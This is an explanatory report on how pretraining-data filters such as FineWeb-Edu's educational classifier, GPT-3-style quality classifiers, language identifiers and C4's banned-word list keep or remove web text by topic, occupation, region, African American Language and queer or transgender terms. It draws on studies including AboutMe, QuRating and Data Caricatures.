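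Some of the newspaper results would probably carry over to FineWeb-Edu's classifier. It would likely give lower scores to articles that use "I" and "you", since Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that it scores pages higher when they are rewritten in an impersonal style. The advantage for long articles should be smaller, because the classifier reads only about the first 400 words. The advantage for sports might well disappear, since FineWeb-Edu's filter cuts the topic to a fifth of its original share.

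The gap between districts is much harder to predict. FineWeb-Edu rates pages by how useful they are for teaching, so most match reports and opinion columns from either kind of district would presumably score below its threshold of 3. Rich and poor districts could then have nearly the same average score even if the few articles that pass came mainly from one of them. Anyone repeating the test would therefore need to report retention rates for each kind of district as well as average scores.

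## Which website owners are kept, by occupation and region

The school newspaper study tested one filter on one kind of writer. Li Lucy and colleagues covered a wider range of people by using the "about" pages where website owners introduce themselves. *AboutMe*, their 2024 dataset, covers 10.3 million websites and pairs each "about" page with another page from the same site. Researchers can score the other page with a filter and use the "about" page to see who published it.

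### What the "about" pages reveal

Lucy and colleagues searched 24 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023 for web addresses containing "about", "about-me", "about-us" or "bio". They excluded sites where several pages could have been the owner's self-description, and pages that fastText, a language classifier, scored at 0.5 or lower for English. They then extracted four facts about each owner.

| Fact | Method | Accuracy | Sites covered |
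|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Grouping "about" pages by their words into 50 clusters | Not measured | All |
| Individual or organization | Web address, or a classifier that uses pronouns and personal names | F1 of 89% | All (2.6 million individuals, 7.7 million organizations) |
| Social role | A small language model trained on hand-labelled sentences | F1 of 90% | 78% of individuals |
| Country | Software that matches place names to a geographic database | 91% | 63% |

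Social roles include occupations, family roles and beliefs. If a website owner claims to be a designer and a mother, the analysis counts both roles, but it does not count mentions of the owner's customers. It covers the 780 roles that occur on at least 1,000 sites.

The 91% for countries measures only whether the page mentions a place in the assigned country. In a hand check of 200 pages, 79% of the sites with a detected country came from, or were based in, the country they mentioned most. A firm that lists the places it ships to, for example, could be assigned to the wrong country. If such errors are random, they make regions look more alike than they are.

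Lucy and colleagues left out race and gender because owners state them less often, and guessing them from other clues risks mislabelling people. They looked for neopronouns such as "xe" and found only about 21 sites whose owners seemed to use them. The dataset therefore can't show directly whether a filter favours men or women, and any evidence about gender has to come from roles that are mostly female or male.

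The dataset also covers only people and organizations with their own website, so it leaves out people who write only in forums or on social media. The most common occupations among the individuals are in the arts, design and media. About half of the sites with a known country are North American.

### Ten filters and the topics they keep

The researchers ran ten filters on the sampled pages. Four are classifiers that compare a page with reference text, including the rebuilt GPT-3 filter from the newspaper study. A fifth measures a page's perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia. The sixth is DeepMind's set of rules for MassiveText, and the other four are language classifiers that estimate whether a page is in English.

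Developers have used such scores with very different cutoffs, so Lucy and colleagues simulated two. The strict cutoff keeps the highest-scoring 10% of pages, and the mild one removes the lowest-scoring 10%. An average group therefore has 10% of its pages kept under the strict cutoff and 10% removed under the mild one. A group with 30% of its pages kept under the strict cutoff has an amplification ratio of 3. The table shows the results for the four classifiers with reference texts.

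| Reference text | Topics kept most (strict cutoff) | Roles kept most (strict cutoff) | Roles removed most (mild cutoff) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Research and universities 26%, film 25% | Laureate 35%, soprano 33%, conductor 32%, composer 31% | Wedding planner 21%, home inspector 20%, "momma" 20% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | News 32%, software 20% | Game developer 43%, game designer 39%, data scientist 35% | Home inspector 31%, realtor 26% |
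| Pages cited by Wikipedia | News 28%, clubs 23% | Correspondent 32%, mayor 30% | Quilter 25%, home inspector 24%, crafter 24% |
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages (GPT-3) | News 27%, film 24% | Correspondent 38%, game developer 37% | Home inspector 33%, realtor 24% |

The filters favor pages similar to their reference texts. They favor news whenever the reference set includes pages that Reddit users or Wikipedia editors link to. Wikipedia covers music extensively, and the classifier that uses it as a reference keeps composers' pages at about three times the average rate. Wikipedia has much less on planning weddings or inspecting houses, and the same classifier removes wedding planners' and home inspectors' pages at about twice the average rate.

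The result for "momma" is harder to interpret, because the Wikipedia classifier may be giving low scores to informal writing more than to motherhood itself. "Mama", "mommy" and "mummy" are also among the ten roles it removes most. But "mother", which is far more common and which the dataset counts separately, isn't among the ten most removed roles for any of the filters.

Different steps in one pipeline can also have opposite effects on the same group. The Wikipedia classifier keeps 33% of sopranos' pages under the strict cutoff, but the language classifier CLD3 removes 19% of them under the mild cutoff. Sopranos' pages probably contain many foreign names and titles, which language classifiers can mistake for foreign text. By contrast, fastText ranks the pages of people who call themselves a "mummy" among the most English and keeps 29% of them.

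Some topics are over-represented among both the highest and the lowest scores. For example, the rebuilt GPT-3 filter places 16% of one cluster of personal blogs, which makes up 1.7% of the dataset, in its top tenth and another 16% in its bottom tenth. Keeping only the top tenth would increase these blogs' share of the corpus, while removing only the bottom tenth would reduce it, so calling a topic favoured can be misleading unless the cutoff is stated.

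The type of filter matters as well as the reference text. The perplexity filter and the Wikipedia classifier both learned from Wikipedia, but their average scores for the 50 topics correlate at only 0.38. The perplexity filter's scores correlate with fastText's at 0.86. Both of these filters give low scores to shops and fashion sites, whose pages often list product names and specifications and may originally have consisted mostly of pictures. DeepMind's rules remove 47% of pages in the fashion cluster and 19% in the law cluster, most often because a page has fewer than 50 words.

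### Occupational prestige

Lucy and colleagues compared filter scores with survey ratings of occupational prestige. All five filters built on reference texts gave higher average scores to more prestigious roles. The correlations, between 0.17 and 0.23, are statistically significant, but prestige accounts for only about 3% to 5% of the variation between roles. Salary correlated significantly only with scores from the perplexity filter and DeepMind's rules (0.21 for both). The prestige and salary figures are American, so they may not apply to website owners in other countries.

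This comparison did not control for topic. Historians and realtors differ in prestige, but they also write about different subjects, and Wikipedia covers history far more fully than houses for sale.

Another test by the researchers suggests that subject matter explains at least part of the link. For each role, they identified the words that are unusually common on its pages, then looked at the pages that used these words more than average. These pages scored even higher in roles that a filter already favoured, but no higher, or even lower, in the lowest-scoring roles. Being about history thus seems to help a historian's page, while being about real estate doesn't seem to help a realtor's. But professional vocabulary also goes with a professional style, and the test doesn't separate the two.

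### Individuals and organizations

The filters kept a larger share of individuals' pages than of organizations' pages, although the researchers had expected organizations to do better because they can afford editors. Under the strict cutoff, the rebuilt GPT-3 filter kept 15% of individuals' pages and 8% of organizations' pages, raising the individuals' share from 25% to 37%. DeepMind's rules removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organizations' pages.

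Individuals' websites score higher than organizations' partly because businesses dominate low-scoring topics, such as online shops. But the difference remains when comparing websites on the same topic. With the rebuilt GPT-3 filter, individuals scored significantly higher than organizations in 92% of topics. The classifier trained on pages cited by Wikipedia was the only exception among the filters, with individuals scoring higher in 32% of topics.

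Organizations' pages tend to be shorter and more repetitive, with fewer common words such as "the" and "that". This also helps reconcile the result with the newspaper study, where opinion pieces that used "I" or "you" scored lower. That study compared articles with each other, while here personal writing is compared with product lists and slogans.

FineWeb-Edu's filter may well have a similar effect, since it reduces the share of product pages more than that of personal blogs. But it reduces both relative to reference articles and academic writing, much of which institutions publish.

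### Pages from Asia

Several filters give low scores to pages from Asia. CLD2, a language classifier from Google, is 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Topic accounts for some of this, since 29% of Eastern Asian sites are in a low-scoring cluster about manufacturing equipment.

Mixed language is another cause. Regions with lower English scores had more paragraphs that the classifiers labelled as non-English. Some of those paragraphs were in English but full of product names, personal names or places outside the English-speaking world. Others were in another language because the owner had switched languages or provided a translation. Developers usually apply language classifiers to a whole page, so a page in English and Chinese can fail even if its English half would have passed alone. The true losses are probably larger than the study measured,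 because the researchers had already dropped the pages with the lowest fastText scores.

The losses also affect FineWeb-Edu, regardless of how its educational classifier scores pages. In *AboutMe*, the mild cutoff for fastText was a score of 0.68, which removed a tenth of the pages. FineWeb's developers required a similar score, 0.65, from the same classifier, so they would have removed many of the same pages before judging any on educational quality.

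Lucy and colleagues found no significant relationship between a country's filter scores and its gross domestic product. Three filters showed a weak relationship, but it depended entirely on China, which has a very large economy and low scores. That relationship was also unexpected, since earlier research had suggested that some language technology favours richer countries. But the test used each country's total output rather than its output per person, so it counted India as much richer than New Zealand. It therefore provides little evidence about whether filters disadvantage people in poor countries.

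### What remains when topic is fixed

The researchers ran a regression for each filter to compare the influence of topic, region and type of owner. The table shows the effects for four filters, in standard deviations of each filter's score. The row for American sites combines the paper's separate estimates for region and for core English-speaking countries.

| Difference between two pages | GPT-3 filter, rebuilt | Wikipedia classifier | fastText | CLD3 |
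|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring topic instead of lowest | +0.98 | +0.67 | +0.68 | +0.26 |
| Individual instead of organization | +0.12 | +0.06 | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| American site instead of Asian | −0.06 | −0.16 | +0.19 | +0.22 |
| Twice as long | +0.14 | +0.02 | +0.21 | +0.13 |

Topic has by far the largest effect on the two quality classifiers' scores. For the rebuilt GPT-3 filter, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring topics is about eight times the gap between individuals and organizations. The ratio is about twelve for the Wikipedia classifier. When topic and length are held fixed, both classifiers score American sites slightly below Asian ones.

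The language classifiers still score Asian pages lower when topic and length are fixed. For CLD3, the gap between American and Asian sites is almost as large as the gap between its highest- and lowest-scoring topics. Adjusting the mix of topics would not be enough to keep more English text from Asia, so a developer who wanted to do that would need to change the language step, perhaps by applying it to paragraphs instead of whole pages.

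Together, the features explain 12% of the variation in the rebuilt GPT-3 filter's scores and 4% of the variation in the Wikipedia classifier's scores. Most differences in score between pages therefore have other causes, including differences in subject too fine for 50 clusters to capture. The regressions also leave out social roles, so it is unknown how much of the gap between composers and wedding planners would remain among pages on the same topic.

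### Rating educational value by comparing pairs

None of these ten filters is designed to measure educational value. *QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) applied an educational-value rating to the same websites. Alexander Wettig also led the later paper *Organize the Web*.

The researchers showed GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, two excerpts at a time and asked which had more educational value. The prompt listed clear explanations, step-by-step reasoning, and questions and answers as examples of educational value. In separate prompts, they asked which excerpt had the better writing style, contained more facts and trivia, or required more expertise. They collected judgements on about 250,000 pairs for each criterion and showed every pair in both orders, because the model's choice partly depended on which excerpt came first.

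The researchers used pairs of texts because language models seem better at comparing texts than grading them. In a small test, they ranked ten texts by writing style and measured how closely GPT-3.5 reproduced that order, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-3.5 scored 0.79 when it compared pairs and 0.61 when it graded each text from 1 to 10.

To turn the choices into scores, Wettig and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a score s such that

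probability of preferring B to A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(s_A − s_B))

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if B is ahead by 1 point, and 88% if B is ahead by 2. The researchers trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters to assign scores that fit GPT-3.5's choices. On new pairs where GPT-3.5 had a clear preference, the scores predicted its choice more than 93% of the time. This model rates a long document in segments and averages the results, whereas FineWeb-Edu's classifier rates only the opening.

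### Sampling with a temperature

Instead of applying a hard cutoff, Wettig and colleagues drew pages at random, giving each page a weight of

e^(s ÷ τ)

where s is the page's score, rescaled so that the scores have a standard deviation of 1, and τ is a number called the temperature. As τ approaches 0, the method turns into a hard cutoff. At a very high τ, all pages have nearly the same chance.

The researchers mostly used a temperature of 2. If they keep 10% of a corpus whose scores follow a bell curve, a page with an average score has about a 9% chance of staying. The chance is about 23% for a page two standard deviations above the average and about 3% for a page two below it. A hard cutoff would keep the highest-scoring of these three pages and remove the other two.

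Sampling did not lower the average benchmark score. Models trained on pages chosen for educational value averaged 46.7 over ten benchmarks with either method, while models trained on randomly chosen pages averaged 44.9.

### Which owners an educational rating keeps

Wettig and colleagues then selected 10% of the pages in *AboutMe* by each criterion. With a temperature of 2, the educational rating kept 16% of pages in the research and universities cluster and 15% in the schools cluster, the two highest rates for any topic. The lowest rate was 6%, in the fashion cluster. The next table compares retention rates under sampling and under a hard cutoff for groups near the extremes. In both columns, a rate of 10% leaves a group's share unchanged.

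| Group | Temperature of 2 | Hard cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Topic: children | 14% | 32% |
| Topic: health care | 14% | 30% |
| Topic: online shops | 7% | 2% |
| Topic: cars | 7% | 1% |
| Role: postdoctoral fellow | 17% | 46% |
| Role: classroom teacher | 17% | 45% |
| Role: band | 6% | 1% |
| Region: Sub-Saharan Africa | 10% | 11% |
| Region: North America | 10% | 11% |
| Region: South-Eastern Asia | 9% | 7% |
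| Region: Eastern Asia | 8% | 5% |

Retention varies much less by region than by topic or role. Sub-Saharan Africa has the highest retention rate, by a small margin. Eastern Asia has the lowest, and a hard cutoff would halve its share of the corpus. Its many pages about manufacturing equipment could explain this, as could its multilingual pages. The researchers told GPT-3.5 to ignore language, but the resulting ratings still favoured English when applied to Wikipedia articles in several languages.

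The researchers noticed that some highly rated pages were about schools or universities but did not teach anything. This mistake may explain some of the gains for schools and teachers. A school's announcement of its term dates, for example, could get a high rating just for its subject.

Wettig and colleagues report that their retention rates are "slightly more balanced" than those of the filters that Lucy and colleagues tested. But the comparison is uneven because Wettig and colleagues sampled pages and the earlier rates came from hard cutoffs. When the educational rating was also applied with a hard cutoff, it kept 48% of clinical psychologists' pages, while the highest rate for any role under the four reference-text classifiers was 43%. The better balance therefore seems to come from the sampling rather than the rating.

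Sampling can reduce the effect of a skewed rating on which pages are kept. Suppose a group's pages score half a standard deviation above the average and vary as much as everyone else's. A hard cutoff that keeps 10% of all pages would keep about 22% of this group's, while sampling 10% of all pages using the same scores and a temperature of 2 would keep about 13%.

### Conventionally female roles

Wettig and colleagues noticed that two of their criteria suppressed pages by people in conventionally female roles. Selecting for facts and trivia with a temperature of 2 kept 6% of pages by manicurists and by people who call themselves "mummy", and 7% of pages by beauty therapists and seamstresses. Selecting for required expertise kept 6% of pages by crafters, quilters and people who call themselves "mommy" or "momma", compared with 22% of pages by postdoctoral fellows. With a hard cutoff, the expertise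 criterion kept 66% of pages by postdoctoral fellows and 1% of pages by people who call themselves "momma" or "mummy".

The educational criterion had a different pattern. Under sampling, the five roles it suppressed most were all connected with performing, such as bands, DJs and drummers. Manicurists, makeup artists and stylists joined the lowest group only under a hard cutoff, at 1% each. The roles it amplified most included classroom teachers and speech-language pathologists, both mostly women in the United States. Educational selection therefore seems to favour women who teach or treat people over women who work in beauty, but these results do not show that it disadvantages women's work in general.

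The paper gives no rates within a topic, but the rates for some roles can be roughly compared with those for the closest topic. Under the facts criterion, the retention rate was 7% for both the hair and beauty topic and beauty therapists, and about the same for manicurists. Under the educational criterion, it was 16% for the research topic and 17% for postdoctoral fellows. Topic could therefore account for nearly all of the skew in these roles, as in the invented corpus of science and hobby pages. No topic matches "mommy" or "momma" closely enough for the same comparison, so a penalty for informal style remains possible.

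Whatever the cause, manicurists' share of the text in a corpus built with the hard educational cutoff would be a tenth of their share in the unfiltered websites. The corpus would presumably also contain much less of the practical knowledge they write down.

### Newer classifiers

Both studies are dated. *AboutMe* tested filters from the period of GPT-3 and the first LLaMA models, and *QuRating* used a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. No published study appears to have run the FineWeb-Edu or DCLM classifier on the same websites. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a May 2026 review, still cites *AboutMe* for its claim about excluded communities and topics.

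Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz conducted the closest recent audit, but they had no data on who owned the pages. The preferences they found for certain subjects and an encyclopaedic style would probably hurt shops, beauty businesses and informal blogs here too. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) adds labels for culture, language and region to FineWeb text. Even when its researchers randomly changed some labels, the rarest of 266 combinations of cultural topic and region almost always had at least 260,000 documents. Researchers could use these labels to study how educational filtering affects regions, but not occupations.

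The *QuRating* results for the hard cutoff are probably a better guide to FineWeb-Edu than its other results, because FineWeb-Edu also uses a fixed threshold and keeps a similar fraction of its text. The match is far from exact, though, because FineWeb-Edu's school-level prompt may favour classroom teachers more and postdoctoral fellows less.

A direct test is feasible because Lucy and colleagues released their dataset and Hugging Face's classifier is public. At the speed Hugging Face reports for FineWeb, scoring all 10.3 million sampled pages would take a few hours on a single H100 chip.

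## African American Language in filtered corpora

*AboutMe* has no data on race, but language variety is easier to study because it is visible in the text. For *Data Caricatures*, Nicholas Deas, Blake Vente and colleagues searched 12 open pretraining corpora for African American Language (AAL), then ran 16 filters on AAL texts from several sources. They compare AAL with what they call White Mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans and typical of Wikipedia. Their figures are for the language variety, not its speakers, many of whom also write in standard English.

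### Recognising AAL one word at a time

AAL differs from standard English in grammar as well as vocabulary. "He be driving" contains the habitual "be", which marks something a person does regularly, so the sentence can be true even when he isn't driving. "He at home" omits the copula, the linking verb "is".

Deas and colleagues used an existing classifier to find AAL among billions of pages. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor built it in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016), using 59.2 million tweets sent from known places in the United States. They looked up the racial makeup of the census area around each place, typically home to 600 to 3,000 people. Their model learned four sets of word probabilities, one each for text associated with Black, white, Hispanic and Asian populations. The first set gives relatively high probabilities to spellings such as "iont" for "I don't" and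 "talmbout" for "talking about". A text's AAL score is roughly the share of its words that the model attributes to that set, as *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) explains.

The method finds real AAL in tweets. Habitual "be" was about 12 times as common in tweets by users whom the model aligned with Black neighbourhoods as in tweets by those it aligned with white ones. But the model scores each word separately, so it cannot detect a missing "is". It can give a high score to a page that names many rappers but has no sentence of AAL, and a low score to a page in AAL with standard spelling.

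### Shares in twelve corpora

Deas and colleagues counted a document as AAL if AAL was the most likely of the four labels. They searched eight corpora in full and random samples of the other four, which are marked with an asterisk. C4 appears twice because they also searched a version made without filtering by its list of banned words.

| Corpus | Documents searched | Labelled AAL | Published share |
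|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2* | 176 million | 684,099 | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | 968 million | 1,143,244 | 0.12% |
| Dolma | 2.5 billion | 3,119,429 | 0.12% |
| C4 without its word list | 395 million | 447,032 | 0.11% |
| The Pile | 140 million | 109,333 | 0.08% |
| C4 | 365 million | 280,604 | 0.07% |
| Dolmino-mix | 165 million | 53,937 | 0.03% |
| FineWeb* | 38 million | 10,470 | 0.03% |
| Olmo-mix* | 238 million | 317,178 | 0.02% |
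| DCLM-Baseline* | 105 million | 11,673 | 0.01% |
| OpenWebText | 8 million | 858 | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 968 million | 63,189 | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.8 billion | 15,907 | 0.0009% |

Two of the published shares don't match the counts beside them. Dividing the counts gives about 0.39% for RedPajama-v2 and 0.13% for Olmo-mix. The figures for FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu are consistent.

By those counts, AAL's share falls roughly 31-fold, from 0.028% in FineWeb to 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, giving an amplification ratio of about 0.03. The FineWeb share has a margin of error of ±0.005 percentage points at 99% confidence, so the fall is between about 25-fold and 37-fold. The FineWeb-Edu share has no sampling error because the researchers searched the whole dataset.

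The balance of broad topics cannot explain the 31-fold fall in AAL's share. In Wettig and colleagues' experiment, FineWeb-Edu's filter reduced fashion and beauty, the topic it cut most, to about an eighth of its original share. If the filter had kept AAL pages at the same rate as other pages on the same topic, AAL's share could not have fallen further than that. The released corpus is somewhat more selective than the one in the experiment, but hardly enough to explain the difference. The rest of the fall must come from something the 24 broad topics don't capture, such as the removal of song lyrics, a penalty on style or dialect, or mistakes in the AAL labels.

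DCLM's filter is less likely to remove informal writing than FineWeb-Edu's, but the share of African American Language in DCLM-Baseline, the corpus it produced, is still only about a third of the share in FineWeb. The comparison is rough because DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb went through different cleaning steps.

Deas and colleagues measure under-representation against the American population, citing an estimate that 80% of African Americans, or about 10% of all Americans, speak AAL. That is a very demanding baseline for web pages, because people use AAL more in conversation than in published writing, and many English pages come from outside the United States. But it helps show where the losses occur. If RedPajama-v2 stands in for the lightly filtered web, AAL's share drops about 55-fold from the population to the web, sixfold from the web to FineWeb, and 31-fold from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu.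 The first two figures are rough, because the estimate for RedPajama-v2 is uncertain and the corpora draw on different crawls. Even so, educational filtering probably doesn't cause most of the drop from 10%.

### What native speakers found in the labelled pages

The 31-fold figure depends on how accurate the classifier's labels are. Deas and colleagues had three native AAL speakers with training in linguistics or language processing check 1,054 texts from C4 that the classifier had labelled AAL. The speakers judged, among other things, whether any part of each text had identifiable features of AAL.

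| Classifier's AAL probability | C4 documents in this range | Share with AAL features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| Above 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

Fewer than half of the texts in any range had such features, and the annotators found them least often where the classifier was most confident. The annotators agreed fairly well on this question, so their judgement is unlikely to be the problem. Many of the false positives were lists of search terms or artists' names. A list of rappers from another corpus scored 0.80, as did a block of code full of hash signs. A text scores high only if the model associates nearly every word with AAL, which probably happens more often in lists than in ordinary prose.

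Part of the fall in FineWeb-Edu may therefore come from removing junk, such as pages of search terms that name musicians, which an educational classifier should reject. Other false hits come from varieties that share features or spellings with AAL, such as a passage in Hawaiian Creole that the annotators noticed. Removing these pages reduces the representation of those varieties, but not of AAL.

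A rough calculation suggests that mislabelled documents explain only part of the fall in AAL's share. Averaged over the five ranges, about 42% of C4's labelled documents have AAL features. If the same is true of FineWeb, and every labelled document in FineWeb-Edu is genuine (the assumption most favourable to the filter), genuine AAL's share would still have fallen about 13-fold. For it not to have fallen at all, only about 3% of FineWeb's labelled documents could be genuine, far below the rate in any range that the annotators checked.

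The calculation has two weak points. The five ranges cover only about a fifth of the documents that the classifier labelled AAL in C4. The rest had probabilities below 0.5, and nobody checked them. FineWeb may also contain more or less junk than C4.

The classifier also misses AAL that makes up a small part of a page, such as dialogue in a novel or examples in a linguistics article, and an educational filter may well keep more of that. The paper's example from FineWeb-Edu is a passage on medicinal roots, in heavily respelled dialect, that reads like a folklorist's transcript. Its example from FineWeb is a notice promoting a rapper's new track. These examples are consistent with a filter that removes music promotion and keeps AAL presented as a subject of study, but two documents are too few to prove it.

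FineWeb-Edu therefore quite likely has a much smaller share of pages written mostly in AAL than FineWeb, probably by a factor of ten or more. It is unclear how much of that loss is due to the dialect itself, because corpus counts don't separate dialect from the kinds of page where people use it.

### Sixteen filters on the same texts

Deas and colleagues tested filters directly on two sets of web pages from RedPajama-v2. One set had 235,490 pages to which the classifier assigned an AAL probability of at least 0.8, and the other had the same number of pages with a white-aligned probability of at least 0.8. The filters included a language classifier, harm filters for toxic and sexual text, reference-corpus filters with various trusted sets, and filters based on a large language model's judgement, such as FineWeb-Edu's and QuRating. They put every filter's scores on a common scale and compared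 the two sets' averages.

Thirteen of the 16 filters gave higher average scores to the White Mainstream English pages than to the AAL pages. These included the language and toxicity filters, as earlier research suggests. Blodgett and colleagues found that tools for identifying English performed worse on AAL tweets. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews work in which toxicity models were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in AAL. C4's word list removed AAL pages at nearly seven times the rate of white-aligned ones, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). FineWeb's language classifier had probably removed some AAL too.

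Two of the three exceptions are quality filters whose only trusted text is Wikipedia. This seems odd, because Wikipedia is written in mainstream prose. False hits such as lists of rappers and track titles may explain it. The Wikipedia classifier tested on *AboutMe* favoured musicians' pages, and these filters might favour such lists in the same way. Deas and colleagues didn't test this.

The paper shows the sizes of the gaps only in a chart, where nine of the 16 are marked as statistically significant, and its discussion doesn't single out FineWeb-Edu's classifier. Thirteen out of 16 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the filters share trusted texts and would tend to make similar errors.

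A more serious weakness is the choice of AAL pages. In C4, annotators found AAL features in less than a third of the texts that the classifier gave an AAL probability of 0.8 or more. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the "AAL" set is not AAL, and a filter that gives keyword lists low scores would appear to penalize the dialect. The White Mainstream English pages were also about 50% longer on average, and some quality filters favor longer pages. The researchers did not match the two sets by subject either. The experiment shows how filters treat pages that this classifier labels AAL, which is weaker evidence of how they treat AAL itself.

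A second experiment avoids the doubtful labels by using 11,787 passages from recorded interviews, 10,000 hip hop lyrics and 50,000 tweets, all from collections known to contain AAL or closely associated with it. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the interviews above both other sources, and 12 scored the tweets above the lyrics. The interviews are the closest of the three to everyday speech, so most filters seem to give higher scores to more natural AAL. But the experiment had no White Mainstream English interviews, lyrics or tweets for comparison, so it cannot show whether a filter penalises AAL.

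### The same content in two varieties

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested the effect of dialect while holding content fixed. He wrote short texts in two versions, one in standard English and one in AAL, and asked 19 large language models yes-or-no questions about them. Every model was less likely to judge that the AAL version came from an educated speaker, by 69 percentage points on average. The average gap for judging the tone professional was 77 points.

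Törnberg's result makes it plausible that a similar penalty entered the Llama ratings behind FineWeb-Edu's scores, but it does not show that one did. A model that associates AAL with a lack of education might, for example, score a page lower for coherence and style. However, Törnberg's two questions were about the speaker, while Llama was prompted to rate a page's usefulness in teaching. He used only 15 pairs of texts for those questions, and Llama-3-70B was not among his models.

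Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would score lessons written in both varieties with Hugging Face's public classifier. Paired tweets would be of little use because most would score near zero in either version. The mathematics and logic problems in *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026), each available in both varieties, would be a better start. Recent models still reason less well on the AAL versions.

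### Lyrics, imitation and stereotype

Deas and colleagues distinguish the quantity of AAL in a corpus from its quality, meaning how authentically the text portrays the language of native speakers. A corpus with a large share of AAL could still represent it badly.

Annotators judged that 51% of the C4 texts with AAL features were unlikely to be the work of a native speaker, and 70% of those did not seem to be written by a human. Others were posts from companies' social media accounts, such as "Ball out by clicking the link below", or from forum users who exaggerated AAL features. Only about 42% of the labelled texts had AAL features, so perhaps one in five labelled texts was natural AAL by a native speaker.

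Song lyrics are another large source. About 12% of the AAL documents in C4 share a sequence of eight tokens with a collection of hip hop lyrics. Across all the corpora, between roughly 2% and 50% share a sequence of 13 tokens, which is much less likely to be a coincidence. The true figures could be higher, because variant spellings prevent some matches and no collection of lyrics is complete.

The annotators also judged 29% of C4's AAL texts inappropriate for a language model to produce and 25% stereotypical or harmful in their portrayal of AAL or its speakers. Without C4's word-list filter, both figures were above 40%. The filter removed some text the annotators objected to, along with a great deal of AAL.

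These last percentages warrant caution. The table reports agreement between annotators as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers first reduced each four-point rating to a yes or no.

| Question | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Does the text have AAL features? | 0.75 |
| Did a native speaker write it? | 0.62 |
| Would it be appropriate for a model to produce? | 0.19 |
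| Is it stereotypical or harmful? | −0.02 |

One annotator's answer on stereotype did not help predict another's. Deas and colleagues expected this because they had deliberately left the term undefined to capture personal views. They take the result as a reason to consult a wider range of AAL speakers. Because the 25% is an average of three people's differing reactions, three other people could have produced a very different number. A developer would have to decide whose judgement counts before using such answers to choose which pages to remove. The annotators agreed well enough on native authorship to support the broader claim about imitation, although agreement drops to 0.10 on the original four-point scale.

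### When more AAL text is not better

If much of the AAL on the web is lyrics, advertising and parody, a filter that removes it might benefit AAL speakers. The training text doesn't label songs as songs, so a model could learn to associate AAL with boasting and profanity. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, compared the AAL of three models with that of native speakers and found that the models reproduced stereotypes about African Americans. They did not trace the stereotypes to the training data, but a corpus full of caricature is an obvious possible cause.

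The argument applies to only some of the text. Deas and colleagues acknowledge that hip hop is an important part of Black culture, and many lyrics contain authentic AAL grammar. They object to lyrics standing in for the whole variety. Removing lyrics makes the remaining AAL more typical of everyday speech only if enough everyday speech remains. FineWeb-Edu has 15,907 documents labelled as AAL out of 1.8 billion, and an educational filter's criteria don't favour natural conversation over parody, since neither teaches a school subject.

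A model needs AAL text to understand AAL as well as to imitate it. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) found that its Black American participants tended to want mainstream English from a model in formal settings and were more interested in AAL in casual ones. A user who wants a formal reply may still write the question in AAL. Even unrepresentative AAL text might help a model understand that question, but only tests on trained models, such as perplexity on AAL tweets, can show how much, and Deas and colleagues trained no models.

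They recommend that developers involve AAL speakers in choosing sources, particularly for medical and legal uses. They also warn that collecting more text without the community's consent could expose private information. Changing the filter would not be enough, because the web has few transcripts of everyday AAL. The interview passages in their experiment total well under a million words.

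## Queer slang and words for gender identity

Text by and about queer people, like text in AAL, can fail a harm filter, a quality filter or both. In queer slang, "cunty" is a compliment. A harm filter might remove a drag performer's post that uses the word because it looks obscene, while a quality filter might remove the same post because it is chatty and short. A developer who wants to keep such posts needs to know which filter removes them, since shortening a list of banned words won't keep a post that the quality filter rejects.

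### The word list behind C4

Early evidence pointed to harm filters, particularly C4's, which excludes any page containing a word from a list of banned words. The list's compilers originally wrote it to keep obscenities out of a search engine's suggestions, and it includes "sex" as well as slurs. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* compares C4 with a version made without the list. The list removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens, presumably because longer pages are more likely to contain a banned word.

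The researchers also measured how strongly 22 sets of identity words were linked to removal. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had the strongest link. In a hand check of 50 removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these pages were about same-sex relationships, including marriage. The list therefore removed much of what its users wanted to remove, but also ordinary pages that used the same words.

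The deletions also affected how models split words. Google built the tokenizer for its T5 model from the filtered text, so the tokenizer has no token for "sex" and breaks the word into "s" and "ex".

### Newer filters and safety classifiers

Stranisci and colleagues tested C4's word list again in 2026, along with three other harm filters. HateBase is a list of mostly racist and misogynist slurs. The other two are classifiers. One is the toxicity filter for Dolma, an open pretraining corpus, and the other is HateBERT, which was trained on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse. The researchers also tested three safety classifiers that developers use after training to check a model's inputs and outputs. The table shows how often each system flagged sentences that mention cisgender or transgender people.

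| System | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| HateBase slur list | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% |
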